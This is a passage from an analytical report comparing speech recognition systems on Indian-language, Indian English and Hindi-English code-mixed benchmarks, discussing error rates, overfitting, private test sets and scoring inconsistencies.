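| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 19.9% | +7.8 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 13.8% | 20.4% | +6.6 |
| Sarvam Audio | 14.2% | 14.2% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 18.6% | 64.2% | +45.6 |
| Deepgram Nova 3 | 24.3% | 67.8% | +43.5 |

For Tamil, GPT-4o Transcribe did slightly worse than Sarvam Audio on FLEURS, but it made more than four times as many errors on the phone conversations. Gaps like this could come from different scoring, harder audio, or overfitting, where a system has adapted to a particular test and does worse on anything else.

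OIWER is more lenient than plain WER, so the difference in scoring can't explain the higher error rates on the phone conversations, and the table probably understates how much harder they were. Sarvam Audio has the same score on both tests, but its plain WER on Voice of India would almost certainly be above 14.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the tests used different measures and Josh Talks doesn't say how it normalised the FLEURS transcripts before scoring them.

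Harder audio must account for some of the gap, since five of the six systems did worse despite the more lenient scoring. The benchmark's own results give a rough idea of how much sound quality matters. Averaged across languages, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rose from 13.4% on the quarter of clips with the best sound to 23.4% on the quarter with the worst, and Scribe v2's rose by a similar amount. That ten-point rise is large, but much smaller than the 45.6 points that GPT-4o Transcribe lost. Unscripted speech is also harder in ways that a measure of sound quality doesn't capture.

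GPT-4o Transcribe may have failed completely on many clips, rather than just getting more words wrong. The smaller GPT-4o Mini Transcribe did better on the same Tamil recordings, with 51.9%, which would be odd if difficult audio were the only problem. *Voice of India* attributes the most extreme scores of systems in this group to failed language detection and invented text. Read sentences of about 12 seconds give a system more speech to identify the language from than phone clips half as long.

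Josh Talks emphasises overfitting. FLEURS has been public since 2022, so its sentences or recordings may have ended up in training data. Developers can also overfit without training on the test set, by repeatedly choosing whichever version of a model scores best on it. They may also legitimately train on FLEURS's training portion, which makes a model more familiar with this type of sentence.

But the Tamil results are weak evidence of overfitting. A system that had overfitted to FLEURS should do well on it, and GPT-4o Transcribe and Deepgram Nova 3 were already the two worst there. Josh Talks reports that five of the six systems fell two to four places on Voice of India, but it ranked them against a larger group on that test and only against each other on FLEURS. If the same six are ranked on both tests, the only real change is that Sarvam Audio moves from fourth to first. The two weakest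 systems were the same on both tests, but they did much worse on Voice of India than their FLEURS results suggested.

A better test for overfitting would be to record new speakers reading new Tamil sentences of the same kind. If a system did much worse on those than on FLEURS, difficult audio couldn't be the reason.

### Public and private tests

Overfitting is the main argument for keeping a test set private. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, added private English recordings in May 2026 for this reason. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that developers may train on public test sets or look for training data that closely resembles them. The leaderboard doesn't publish scores for individual private sets, which makes it harder to target one of them.

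Private recordings only partly solve the problem. The two companies that supplied them also sell training data to developers. Hugging Face asked the companies not to sell the test recordings, but acknowledges that similar data from the same supplier could still help a model score better. It therefore uses two suppliers and leaves the private sets out of the default average.

Voice of India's recordings all come from one source. The paper doesn't say what happened to the thousands of hours that passed the language check but didn't enter the benchmark. A model trained on them would have the same kind of home advantage as one trained on IndicVoices, even if its training data included no test clips.

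Josh Talks says that no model provider sees the private audio, but 11 of the 14 systems in the paper are commercial services, and testing one normally means sending it the recordings. The companies wouldn't receive the reference transcripts, but the audio stays private only if they don't keep and reuse it.

Because the test set is private, outsiders can't listen to a disputed clip or count mistakes in the transcripts. They can ask Josh Talks to test a system on the set, and they can check the public scoring program for a faulty formula, but neither would reveal a systematic mistake in the transcripts. An independent group could check the transcripts by transcribing a few hundred randomly chosen clips itself under a confidentiality agreement.

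Public and private test sets are most useful together. Anyone can repeat a result on IndicVoices and examine the errors, while a private set can show whether the result holds on speech that developers are less likely to have trained on.

### Builders who also compete

AI4Bharat helped build Voice of India and also develops recognisers that appear in its rankings. One of them, IndicConformer, drafted the reference transcripts in four languages.

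The conflict of interest became more important in September 2026, when Bodhan AI reported that its model *Indic-Transcribe-core* had the lowest average error rate on the benchmark, at 8.7% compared with 10.7% for Saaras v3. AI4Bharat is a named co-author of the model. The model had the lowest error rate in all 15 languages, tying with another Bodhan AI model in Chhattisgarhi.

There is no evidence that its developers trained on the test recordings. But people who helped design a benchmark know which kinds of speech and spelling score well on it, and that can influence how they build a model. The April results, however, don't suggest that the benchmark automatically favours AI4Bharat, since Sarvam Audio beat IndicConformer in 14 of the 15 languages.

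Indic DiarBench has a similar problem, since Sarvam AI built it with AI4Bharat and Sarvam's own system came first on it. Kaushal Bhogale and Mitesh Khapra, who co-wrote Indic DiarBench, also worked on Voice of India, so the two benchmarks do not independently confirm each other. Indic DiarBench is at least public, so a competitor who doubts the result can rerun it.

### One benchmark, several scores

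Published Voice of India scores for the same system can differ by several points. The table compares scores from the April paper, two reports that Josh Talks released in August, and the September model card. One August report covers ElevenLabs' system, and the other is *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026).

| System and language | April paper | August, ElevenLabs report | August, Microsoft report | September model card |
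|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hindi | 6.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tamil | 15.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 15.5% |
| Scribe v2, Tamil | 20.4% | 15.4% | 15.3% | not listed |
| IndicConformer, Tamil | 19.9% | 16.2% | 16.0% | 16.2% |
| IndicConformer, Malayalam | 26.0% | 28.2% | 20.9% | 28.2% |
| Saaras v3, Tamil | not tested | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Between April and August, the Tamil error rates of three unrelated systems, from Google, ElevenLabs and AI4Bharat, fell by about a fifth to a quarter. A change in the test, such as longer lists of accepted spellings, is the more plausible explanation, because all three systems are unlikely to have improved by similar amounts at the same time.

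That doesn't explain why IndicConformer's Malayalam score differs by 7.3 points between two reports from the same month. Gemini 3 Flash's Malayalam score differs by almost as much, at 30.1% in the Josh Talks report on ElevenLabs and 23.0% in the one on Microsoft. The ElevenLabs report is marked as a draft, and neither report explains the difference.

The September figures for Gemini 3 Pro make its competitors look further ahead. Saaras v3 led it in Hindi by 0.9 points in August, but by 5.5 points on the model card. Saaras v3 has the same Hindi score in both, so the whole change comes from Gemini's score. Bodhan AI may have used a different version of Gemini or given it different instructions. The August figures are probably a better guide to what Gemini can do, because both reports agree on them and poorly chosen settings can easily raise an error rate.

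Differences of a few points are therefore meaningful only within a single table, and sometimes not even there. Much larger gaps have remained after every change. For example, Deepgram Nova 3's error rate in Tamil was 67.8% in April and still above 66% in both August reports.

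## Indian English

The best recognisers in 2026 tests transcribe clearly recorded Indian English almost as accurately as American English. In 2023, every freely available system in the main test made more than twice as many errors on Indian English as on a standard English test. The gap is still wide with background noise.

### Sounds, rhythm and names

Accents vary with the speaker's first language, but some features are common across India. *Anuvani-LID* (2026), a paper on software that identifies Indian languages from speech, lists the consonants in the table. The vowels come from *Study of Indian English Pronunciation Variabilities relative to Received Pronunciation* (2022), which compares Indian English with a standard British accent. The word pairs illustrate possible confusions and aren't errors reported in either paper.

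| Sound | Common Indian pronunciation | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|
| *t* and *d* | retroflex, with the tongue tip curled back | "ten" and "den" |
| *p*, *t* and *k* at the start of a word | without the usual puff of air | "pack" and "back" |
| *th* | a sound closer to *t* or *d* | "thin" and "tin" |
| *v* and *w* | the same sound for both | "vest" and "west" |
| gliding vowels, as in "late" | a single vowel, often short | "late" and "let" |

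British and American speakers release a puff of air after the *t* in "ten" but not after the *d* in "den". An Indian *t* without the puff can therefore sound like an American *d*.

Other features depend on the speaker's first language. Vowel length distinguishes words in Dravidian languages but not in Bengali or Assamese, so "ship" and "sheep" may sound more alike from a Bengali speaker than from a Tamil speaker.

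Indian English also has a different rhythm. British and American speakers stress some syllables strongly and shorten the others. *Anuvani-LID* cites research showing that Indian English differs from British English in the length, loudness and pitch of syllables. These differences could make it harder to recognise short words such as "of" or to find the boundaries between words, but it is unclear how many errors they cause.

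*Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation* (O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen, 2023) measured confusions between individual sounds in 600 recordings of four Hindi speakers reading English sentences. The recogniser was a version of Meta's wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, an audiobook dataset. It had no separate language model to turn its output into likely words, so its spelling stayed close to the sounds. The researchers converted the transcripts into sounds with an American pronouncing dictionary and compared them with the original sentences. The recogniser got these three sounds wrong most often for Hindi speakers.

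| Sound | Correct, according to the recogniser's output | Correct, according to human annotators | Recogniser's most common substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "oy", as in "boy" | 57.5% | 95.0% | the vowel of "buy" (25.0%) |
| "ow", as in "now" | 69.7% | 79.3% | the vowel of "no" (15.9%) |
| "th", as in "thin" | 71.8% | 41.4% | *t* (21.1%) |

People may notice an accent feature that causes few recognition errors and miss one that causes many. The annotators marked 45.9% of the *th* sounds as *t*, more than twice the recogniser's rate. But they accepted nearly every "oy", while the recogniser got more than two in five wrong. The "oy" percentages are rough because they could come from as few as 40 examples.

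The researchers also published a full count of confusions for one Hindi speaker. The most frequent was *d* for *t*, which they attribute to retroflex *t* sounds and *t* sounds without a puff of air. The errors were generally similar among speakers with the same first language, which suggests that training on more speech with these features would help many people.

Context often helps a recogniser choose between words such as "vest" and "west", because only one fits the sentence. It helps much less with names. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a speaker with an Indian accent read the name "Kimberley Macdonald", Whisper large-v3 transcribed it as "kim ming mc-donnell". "Kimberley Macdonald" is common in English text, so the error is more likely due to the accent than to unfamiliarity with the name. Indian names of people and places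 can be harder still for a recogniser trained mostly on Western English, because their spellings are rare in its training data.

Context can also lead a recogniser to replace an unusual phrase with a common one. In the same study, "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

### Svarah in 2023

Javed, Joshi and colleagues (2023) created Svarah, a test set of Indian English, because the usual English tests contained so little of it. Svarah has 9.6 hours of speech from 117 people in 65 districts across 17 or 19 states (the paper gives both figures). The speakers have 19 first languages, an average of about six people per language.

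The team found the speakers through a network of professional translators. All were fluent in English and had at least a university degree, so Svarah doesn't show how well recognisers work for people with less schooling. The speakers recorded themselves with a phone app that played each recording back so they could check it for background noise.

Svarah has three kinds of speech:

- **Read speech (1.4 hours):** sentences from Wikipedia.
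- **Unscripted speech (6.4 hours):** answers to questions about topics such as cooking, travel and films.
- **Everyday tasks (1.7 hours):** requests to order groceries, make digital payments or use government services.

The researchers tested six open systems, including three sizes of Whisper, and two commercial ones, each with an American and an Indian setting. They compared the results with those on LibriSpeech and on recordings of native English speakers from the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same short paragraph. The table shows each system's WER in 2023.

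| System | Transcribed English used in training (hours) | Svarah | LibriSpeech | Native speakers in the Speech Accent Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 438,000 | 7.2% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Whisper medium | 438,000 | 8.3% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Whisper base | 438,000 | 13.6% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Nvidia Conformer | 24,500 | 14.6% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Data2Vec | 960 | 24.5% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 960 | 24.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
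| HuBERT | 960 | 25.6% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| WavLM | 100 | 33.7% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Google, Indian setting | not published | 20.7% | not tested | 63.7% |
| Google, American setting | not published | 30.0% | not tested | 16.8% |
| Azure, American setting | not published | 20.9% | not tested | 24.2% |
| Azure, Indian setting | not published | 21.3% | not tested | 30.1% |

LibriSpeech scores were a poor guide to accuracy on Indian English. Wav2vec 2.0 made fewer errors than Whisper large on LibriSpeech, where having trained on LibriSpeech data gave it an advantage, but more than three times as many on Svarah. Javed and colleagues think Whisper did best on Svarah because its training data was varied. This is plausible, but the systems also differ in design and amount of training data.

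The commercial results are hard to trust. Azure's American setting got 24.2% of words wrong for native speakers reading a simple paragraph, while most of the open systems got about 3% or less wrong on the same text. A mistake in the settings or the scoring seems more likely than such poor recognition. Azure's figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives error rates of 24.0% for read speech, 10.1% for unscripted speech and 15.7% for everyday tasks. Read speech is the smallest part of Svarah, so the overall rate should be well below the reported 20.9%.

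The open systems made the most errors on everyday tasks.

| System | Read | Unscripted | Everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 6.2% | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| Nvidia Conformer | 12.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 22.8% | 23.4% | 34.6% |

One prompt was "Add 2kg Tomato, 1 Cadbury Chocolate to my shopping cart", and others included bank names and long account numbers. A shop or bank that relied on the score for read speech would have underestimated its errors by almost half.

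Accuracy also varied with the speaker's first language. Whisper large had error rates of 4.5% for Maithili speakers and 5.3% for Hindi and Tamil speakers, but 9.8% for Nepali, 10.1% for Assamese and 11.6% for Bodo speakers. The rate for Malayalam speakers was 8.1%, so accuracy varied even between Tamil and Malayalam, which are both Dravidian languages. These scores are only rough because so few speakers of each language were tested, but the open systems mostly had their highest error rates for the same groups.

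### Engineering lectures

A much larger study, *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee, 2023), compared Indian speakers with each other. The researchers collected 9,860 lectures by 332 speakers, about 8,740 hours in total, from the National Programme on Technology Enhanced Learning (NPTEL), a government-funded project that publishes university courses online. They compared YouTube's automatic captions and the output of a small English-only Whisper model with NPTEL's own transcripts.

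They had no information from the lecturers about themselves, so they inferred it:

- **Gender and caste group:** a program guessed both from the lecturer's full name. Its developers claimed 96% accuracy for gender and 75% for caste. Rai and colleagues checked the caste labels of 50 lecturers and found 80% correct.
- **Region:** the researchers used the lecturer's CV or, if it gave no region, the surname.
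- **Experience:** they used the year in which the lecturer started teaching, according to the CV or a profile page.
- **Speech rate:** they divided the number of words in the transcript by the length of the lecture, then sorted the lectures into slow, average and fast.

The table shows the median WER for each group.

| Group | YouTube captions | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| North India | 13.6% | 10.8% |
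| West India | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| East India | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| South India | 15.4% | 12.4% |
| Women | 13.6% | 9.6% |
| Men | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Started teaching by 1980 | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| Started in 1981–1990 | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| Started in 1991–2000 | 14.9% | 11.9% |
| Started in 2001 or later | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| Engineering | 14.8% | 12.2% |
| Other subjects | 13.5% | 11.0% |

Whisper made fewer errors than the other system in every group. The regional gap was under two points for both systems, which is small given how different the speakers' first languages are. The estimate of the gender gap is based on only about 18 women. The significance tests also treated each lecture as independent, although each speaker gave about 30 lectures, so the smaller differences are probably less certain than the paper reports.

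Error rates were highest for lecturers who started by 1980, but age or accent may not be the whole reason. Rai and colleagues found that these lecturers often repeated words and used fillers such as "um", which the transcripts included. The lecturers also tended to write on a blackboard, which added noise.

Slow lectures had more errors than fast ones. YouTube's median error rate was 15.3% for slow speech and 13.9% for fast speech, and Whisper's median was also higher for slow speech. The paper's Whisper medians for the three speeds are all below its overall median of 11.8%, which is impossible, so only their order is useful. Rai and colleagues suggest that long syllables lead recognisers to add words, but the difference may also come from how they measured speed. If a transcriber left words out, the lecture would appear slower, and the words that the recogniser correctly included would count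 as insertions. Insertions accounted for most of the difference between slow and fast lectures.

The difference between caste groups was small, at under one point, and the labels are unreliable. The paper calls the difference significant for YouTube but not for Whisper, which is inconsistent because Whisper's test statistic was slightly larger.

The subject of the lecture mattered more than anything about the speaker. Whisper's average WER was 18% in computer science, 15% in chemistry, and 10% in both nanotechnology and agriculture. Technical vocabulary and equations read from a blackboard may explain some of this difference. The two systems also tended to do badly on the same lectures, with a correlation of 0.81. Difficult audio or mistakes in the transcripts could cause that.

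### Where the gap stands in 2026

Ginjala and colleagues tested nine open models on read sentences from Common Voice, including 511 clips from speakers who reported an Indian accent.

| Model | Indian | American | English (England) | Indian minus American (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 7.2% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 7.8% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 2.0 |
| Granite Speech 2B | 10.4% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 2.1 |
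| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 11.1% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 3.6 |
| Granite Speech 8B | 12.9% | 10.6% | 9.4% | 2.3 |
| Whisper medium | 13.2% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 4.4 |
| Whisper small | 17.6% | 11.5% | 13.1% | 6.1 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.0% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 11.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 25.2% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 8.8 |

The two most accurate models show only a small gap in accuracy between Indian and American speakers. The gap looks larger in comparisons with other native accents, since Canary-Qwen scored 4.8% for Canadians and 4.0% for Australians. The speakers read different sentences, so some of these differences may come from the text.

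Whisper large-v3 did worse than the much smaller Whisper models because it added more words that weren't spoken. It inserted 495 words across the 511 Indian clips, about half of its errors. Ginjala and colleagues classed 43% of the inserted words as repetition loops, so a few clips with long loops could account for many of the insertions. Large-v3 substituted fewer words than the smaller models, so it recognised Indian speech better when it didn't add text.

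*Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) compared word error rates across accents. With clean audio alone, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of 7.2% for Indian speakers, 6.7% for Americans and 8.8% for British speakers. The gap between Indian and American speakers was much wider for a version of Whisper designed to use both sound and video, at 21.5% and 12.9%.

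Accent made little difference in one test of researchers discussing their work on language technology. *PAREDA* (2026) recorded Indian and Australian speakers, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had a WER of 8.96% on the Indian speech and 8.62% on the Australian. The lowest WER in the study, 4.08%, was for Indian speech transcribed by CrisperWhisper, a modified Whisper model. These speakers are used to discussing technical subjects in English, so the result may not apply to most Indians.

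Developers of Indian recognisers have published little about their accuracy in English. Sarvam AI's *Introducing Saaras V3* presents Svarah as the company's English benchmark. Shivam reports the company's claim that Saaras v3 had a lower WER on the test than Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o Transcribe, Deepgram Nova 3 and ElevenLabs Scribe v2. Sarvam AI released the scores in a chart, and neither text states them. Pratyush Kumar, the company's co-founder, announced the results and also co-wrote the Svarah paper. Svarah has been public since 2023, so any of these systems could have been trained on it.

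Bodhan AI lists Indian English among the languages its Indic-Transcribe models support, and says it tested one of the models on speakers from 19 states. That matches the description of Svarah, but neither model card gives a score for English.

The Open ASR Leaderboard's private recordings include about an hour of Indian English read aloud and 1.4 hours of conversation, but Hugging Face publishes only one average for all non-American accents.

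For clear speech, the best systems with published scores have narrowed the accuracy gap between Indian and American English to only 0.5 to 2 points. Some other systems still have a wider gap, and these tests contain few of the Indian names, addresses and account numbers that businesses need to transcribe.

Noise widens the gap again. When *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* added background voices five decibels quieter than the speaker, Gemini 2.5 Flash's WER rose to 43.1% for Indian speakers, 34.3% for British speakers and 27.3% for Americans. The margins of error are wide, but Ginjala and colleagues found a similar pattern with milder noise. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian speakers and fell slightly for Canadians. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may perform better in noise.

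### Accent, recording quality and unfamiliar names

None of these studies cleanly separates the causes of errors, but Svarah allows a rough estimate for Whisper large. Its WER was 2.7% on LibriSpeech, 6.2% on Svarah's read sentences and 11.2% on everyday tasks. The first increase of 3.5 points combines the effects of accent, phone recordings and different vocabulary. The same group of speakers recorded both the read sentences and the everyday tasks using the same app, so accent and recording quality can't explain much of the further 5-point increase. Names, brands and numbers probably explain most of it, and differences in how numbers were written may explain some.

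Recording conditions can matter more than accent or names. The babble added about 21 points to Gemini's WER for Americans and 36 points for Indian speakers. The larger increase for Indian speakers suggests that noise makes the effect of accent worse. This may be because noise hides some of the sounds in a word, so the recogniser relies more on patterns it learned from other accents.

Attributing a whole error rate to accent can be misleading, as results for Nepali speakers show. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports an error rate of about 38% for a large Whisper model on Nepali-accented English. Whisper large had an error rate of 9.8% on the Nepali speakers in Svarah. The speakers in the two sets may have different accents, but a fourfold difference suggests that the recordings, sentences or reference transcripts also differ a great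 deal.

Railway stations have poor sound, and their announcements contain important names and numbers. *Bilingual ASR Benchmark for Indian Railway PA Announcements* (2026) reports a WER of 28.9% for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B on recorded announcements, compared with 7.8% for the same model on the Indian clips in Common Voice. The announcements are in two languages, so English accounts for only part of the errors.

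WER was also a poor guide to whether a model would get a passenger's train number right. Google's Chirp 2 had a higher WER than Whisper large-v3 (45.0% versus 35.0%), but it got 78.5% of the train numbers right, compared with 63.3% for Whisper.

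## Speech that mixes Hindi and English

In a June 2026 test of everyday Hindi, all ten recognisers misrecognised a larger share of the English words than of the Hindi words. The overall word error rate (WER) can understate the harm from these errors, because people often switch to English for the key word, such as "ticket" or "payment".

### Hindi grammar, English words

A mixed sentence usually has a main language, which supplies the grammar, and a second language, which supplies words or phrases. Linguists call these the matrix language and the embedded language. This example is adapted from the model card of Bodhan AI's Indic-Transcribe-flex:

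मैंने कल पांच बजे तीन files upload कीं
(*maiṁne kal pāṁc baje tīn files upload kīṁ*, "I uploaded three files at five o'clock yesterday")

The verb comes last, as is usual in Hindi. To use "upload" as a verb, the speaker adds a form of करना (*karnā*, "to do"). The form here, *kīṁ*, is feminine plural to agree with "files", so the English noun is treated as feminine in Hindi.

Mixing can also happen inside a word. The model card gives the sentence once with फाइल्स (*phāils*), which has the English plural ending, and once with फाइलें (*phāileṁ*), which has a Hindi one. Whether "file" still counts as English depends on the speaker and the situation. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoSE-E* that this distinction hardly matters for a recogniser, which has to transcribe the word correctly in either case.

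### How mixed is a sentence?

The Code-Mixing Index (CMI) measures how much of a sentence is outside its dominant language:

CMI = 100 × (1 − *m* / (*n* − *u*))

Here *n* is the number of words, *u* is the number that belong to no particular language, such as names, and *m* is the number in the most common language. The example has eight words, six Hindi and two English, so its CMI is 100 × (1 − 6/8) = 25. A sentence in one language scores 0, and an even split between two languages scores 50.

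The result depends on how the annotator classifies words. If the transcript has the digits 5 and 3 and the annotator treats them as neutral, the CMI rises to 100 × (1 − 4/6) = 33.3. If the speaker says फाइलें and the annotator calls it Hindi, the CMI falls to 12.5.

CMI also does not depend on word order. A sentence that ends with one long English phrase can have the same score as one that changes language at every word. Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriSwitch*, found that the balance between languages and the frequency of switching were largely independent in 16 African languages and varieties, so they also counted the switches. The example has two switches, one before "files" and one after "upload".

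### One sentence, one language label

Whisper uses one language label for the whole sentence, so the Hindi label makes it more likely to write even the English words "files" and "upload" in Devanagari. The table shows four possible transcripts of the example, the last of which is invented for illustration.

| Transcript | Treatment of the English words |
|---|---|
| मैंने कल पांच बजे तीन files upload कीं | kept in Latin letters |
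| मैंने कल पांच बजे तीन फाइल्स अपलोड कीं | written in Devanagari |
| I uploaded three files at five o'clock yesterday | kept, but the Hindi is translated |
| मैंने कल पांच बजे तीन फल आप लो कीं | replaced by फल (*phal*, "fruit") and आप लो (*āp lo*, "you take") |

A Hindi reader would accept either of the top two, and so would a metric that accepts both scripts.

Gupta and colleagues documented the translation error in a fast version of Whisper large-v3. They tested systems on computer-generated recordings of workplace requests that mixed English with Spanish, French, German or Mandarin, and let each system detect the language itself. Whisper translated the speech instead of transcribing it, and its WER on German-English was 61.5%, compared with 2.7% for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2.

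However, the translations kept most of the meaning. The researchers had a language model answer questions about each request, once from the correct transcript and once from the recogniser's. For Whisper's German-English transcripts, 9.2% of the answers differed. A translation might therefore be good enough for sending a request to the right department, though not for captioning a video. The study didn't include Hindi.

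Errors are harder to repair when the recogniser replaces a word with one that sounds similar. *Dialect Matters* (2026) found such errors in recordings of Garhwali, a language of the Himalayan state of Uttarakhand whose speakers often use English words. A recogniser trained on Hindi correctly transcribed fewer than 5% of the words missing from a Hindi spelling checker, and it replaced many of them with valid Hindi words. The missing words include Garhwali as well as English ones, so the figure isn't a rate for English alone.

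If Whisper settles on English instead, it can transcribe the Hindi badly. The model card for *Whisper-Hindi2Hinglish-Prime*, a Hinglish version of Whisper, compares its output with that of the original large-v3. Where the Hinglish model wrote "Aap pandrah log hain" ("you are fifteen people"), the original wrote "A Pantral Logan". Where it wrote "Kitne saal ki?" ("how many years old?"), the original wrote "Thank you, Sanchez". The card has no human transcripts of these clips, but the Hinglish model's versions are far more plausible.

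### MUCS 2021

Researchers had little public Hinglish speech to work with before the MUCS 2021 competition. One collection, IIT Guwahati's *IITG-HingCoS*, has 25 hours recorded over landlines and mobile phones. *Multilingual and code-switching ASR challenges for low resource Indian languages* describes the competition, whose Hindi-English and Bengali-English speech came from online computer science tutorials. The narrators used English mostly for technical terms.

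| | Hindi-English | Bengali-English |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 89.9 hours | 46.1 hours |
| Ordinary test | 5.2 hours | 7.0 hours |
| Blind test, held back from contestants | 6.2 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Lowest baseline WER on the blind test | 24.7% | 32.4% |

The organisers built three baseline recognisers. The newest design, a transformer, had the lowest average WER on the ordinary test (28.5%) but the highest on the blind test (34.1%). An older statistical design did best on the blind test (also 28.5%). Material repeated from the training data may explain part of this reversal, since the overlap was 33.9% for the ordinary Hindi-English test but only 2.1% for the blind test.

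The transcripts caused much of the difficulty. They were originally scripts for the narrators, and their timing followed the video rather than the speech. When the organisers realigned the training audio with the text, the transformer's average WER on the ordinary test fell from 32.5% to 28.5%.

The same English word was sometimes transcribed in Latin letters and sometimes in Devanagari or Bengali script, although *Dual Script E2E framework for Multilingual and Code-Switching ASR* (2021) notes that contestants had to write each word in its own script. Narrators also read punctuation aloud, and the transcripts might contain either the word "slash" or the symbol.

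For the blind test, annotators put every English word in Latin letters. Accepting English words in either script lowered the baselines' average error rates by only 1.2 to 2.3 points, so most of the errors had another cause.

Developers still use the MUCS data. According to Susrota, which makes dictation software, the small recogniser Qwen3-ASR 0.6B had a WER of 50.7% on the tutorials without extra training, but 24.7% on another Hinglish test. The 2021 transformer had a WER of about 26% on the Hindi-English tutorials. A much newer system is unlikely to be only half as good at recognising Hinglish, so a good score on the MUCS tutorials probably depends partly on having learned how their transcripts are written.

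### Newer Hinglish tests

Three newer test sets cover different kinds of Hinglish:

- **CoSHE-500** is a set of conversational recordings taken from a larger collection by the Indian company Soket Labs.
- **CS-FLEURS** consists of read sentences. Yan, Hamed and colleagues (2025), in *CS-FLEURS*, had GPT-4o write mixed versions of the FLEURS sentences. Bilingual readers rejected about a tenth of them and recorded the rest.
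- **HiACC** has 5.24 hours of read and unscripted speech from adults and children. Singh, Singh and Kadyan (2025), in *HiACC*, reported a WER of about 42% for standard models.

The model card for Trelis' *whisper-hinglish-preview*, a version of Whisper for Hinglish, compares five systems on these sets.

| System | CoSHE-500 | CS-FLEURS | HiACC, adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saaras v3, mixed-script mode | 11.5% | 16.5% | 14.4% |
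| Scribe v2 | 12.4% | 7.6% | 17.0% |
| Trelis' Hinglish Whisper | 13.7% | 10.2% | 12.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 29.7% | 33.9% | 28.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 fine-tuned on Hindi | 74.0% | 34.1% | 60.1% |

Each of the top three systems did best on one test. Scribe v2 made fewer than half as many errors as Saaras v3 on read sentences, but slightly more in conversation. A buyer who looked only at the results for read sentences could therefore pick the wrong system for phone calls.

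The reference transcripts have English words only in Latin letters, so the errors in the bottom two rows may include many correct Devanagari spellings. This may account for much of the 74.0%, since the Hindi version of Whisper has a WER of 11.6% on the ordinary Hindi sentences in FLEURS.

Yan and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate (CER) of 7.3% on speech that mixes languages with the same script, such as Spanish and English, and 32.3% where the scripts differ. The same scoring problem may exaggerate this gap.

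Scores for the same system also vary between sources. On the HiACC adult recordings, Trelis' model leads Saaras v3 by 1.7 points and Scribe v2 by 4.3. The card for another Hindi recogniser, *Tara*, gives Saaras v3 13.2% on the same recordings, and both Scribe v2 and Tara 12.9%. The two developers may have cleaned up the text differently before scoring. On the children's recordings, the three systems on the Tara card scored between 10.1% and 11.7%, slightly better than on the adults'.

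### Scoring only the switched words

Overall WER can hide errors in the English words because they are a minority. Ugan, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *PIER*, proposed the point-of-interest error rate (PIER), which counts only the switched words:

PIER = errors on switched words / number of switched words

If a recogniser writes फल ("fruit") for "files" and gets everything else in the example right, the WER is 1/8, or 12.5%, but the PIER is 1/2, or 50%.

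WER and PIER can move in opposite directions. Ugan and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on Spanish sentences and English sentences, but none that mixed the two. On mixed Spanish-English speech, WER fell from 29.4% to 27.9% because the model had improved at Spanish, while PIER rose from 36.4% to 50.8% because it had become worse at handling switches between the languages.

*Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, June 2026) provides the best comparable evidence for Hindi. Its test has 10.9 hours of speech from 1,062 people in 102 districts, who described pictures in their own words. Three people independently transcribed each recording, writing the English words in both scripts so that a system could use either.

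The researchers measured how often each system replaced a word with a wrong one, not counting words it skipped. Google's Chirp 3 did so for 10.2% of Hindi words and 12.8% of English ones. For Shrutam, an open Hindi recogniser, the figures were 12.8% and 28.3%. The gap between the two languages therefore depends heavily on the system. It may also be partly due to the words themselves, because the Hindi total includes very common words such as है ("is"), while the English words that speakers switch to tend to be longer and rarer.

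### Garbled loanwords

Microsoft's speech-to-text system has particular trouble with English words. In August 2026, Josh Talks counted the English loanwords in the Voice of India phone conversations in eight languages, including Hindi. Microsoft's system wrote 28.85% of 184,113 loanwords in a form that wasn't on the list of accepted spellings, in either script. For six other systems, the share was between 10.1% and 14.5%. (Amazon's figure leaves out Urdu, which its system doesn't transcribe.)

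The report lists words that Microsoft's system got wrong far more often than the best competitor. These are some of the worst.

| Word spoken | Language | Times wrong | Most common output | How it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last | Malayalam | 71 of 74 | ലിസ്റ് | almost "list" |
| question | Bengali | 41 of 41 | কস্টিং | "costing" |
| share | Urdu | 29 of 47 | سہارے | *sahāre*, "supports" |
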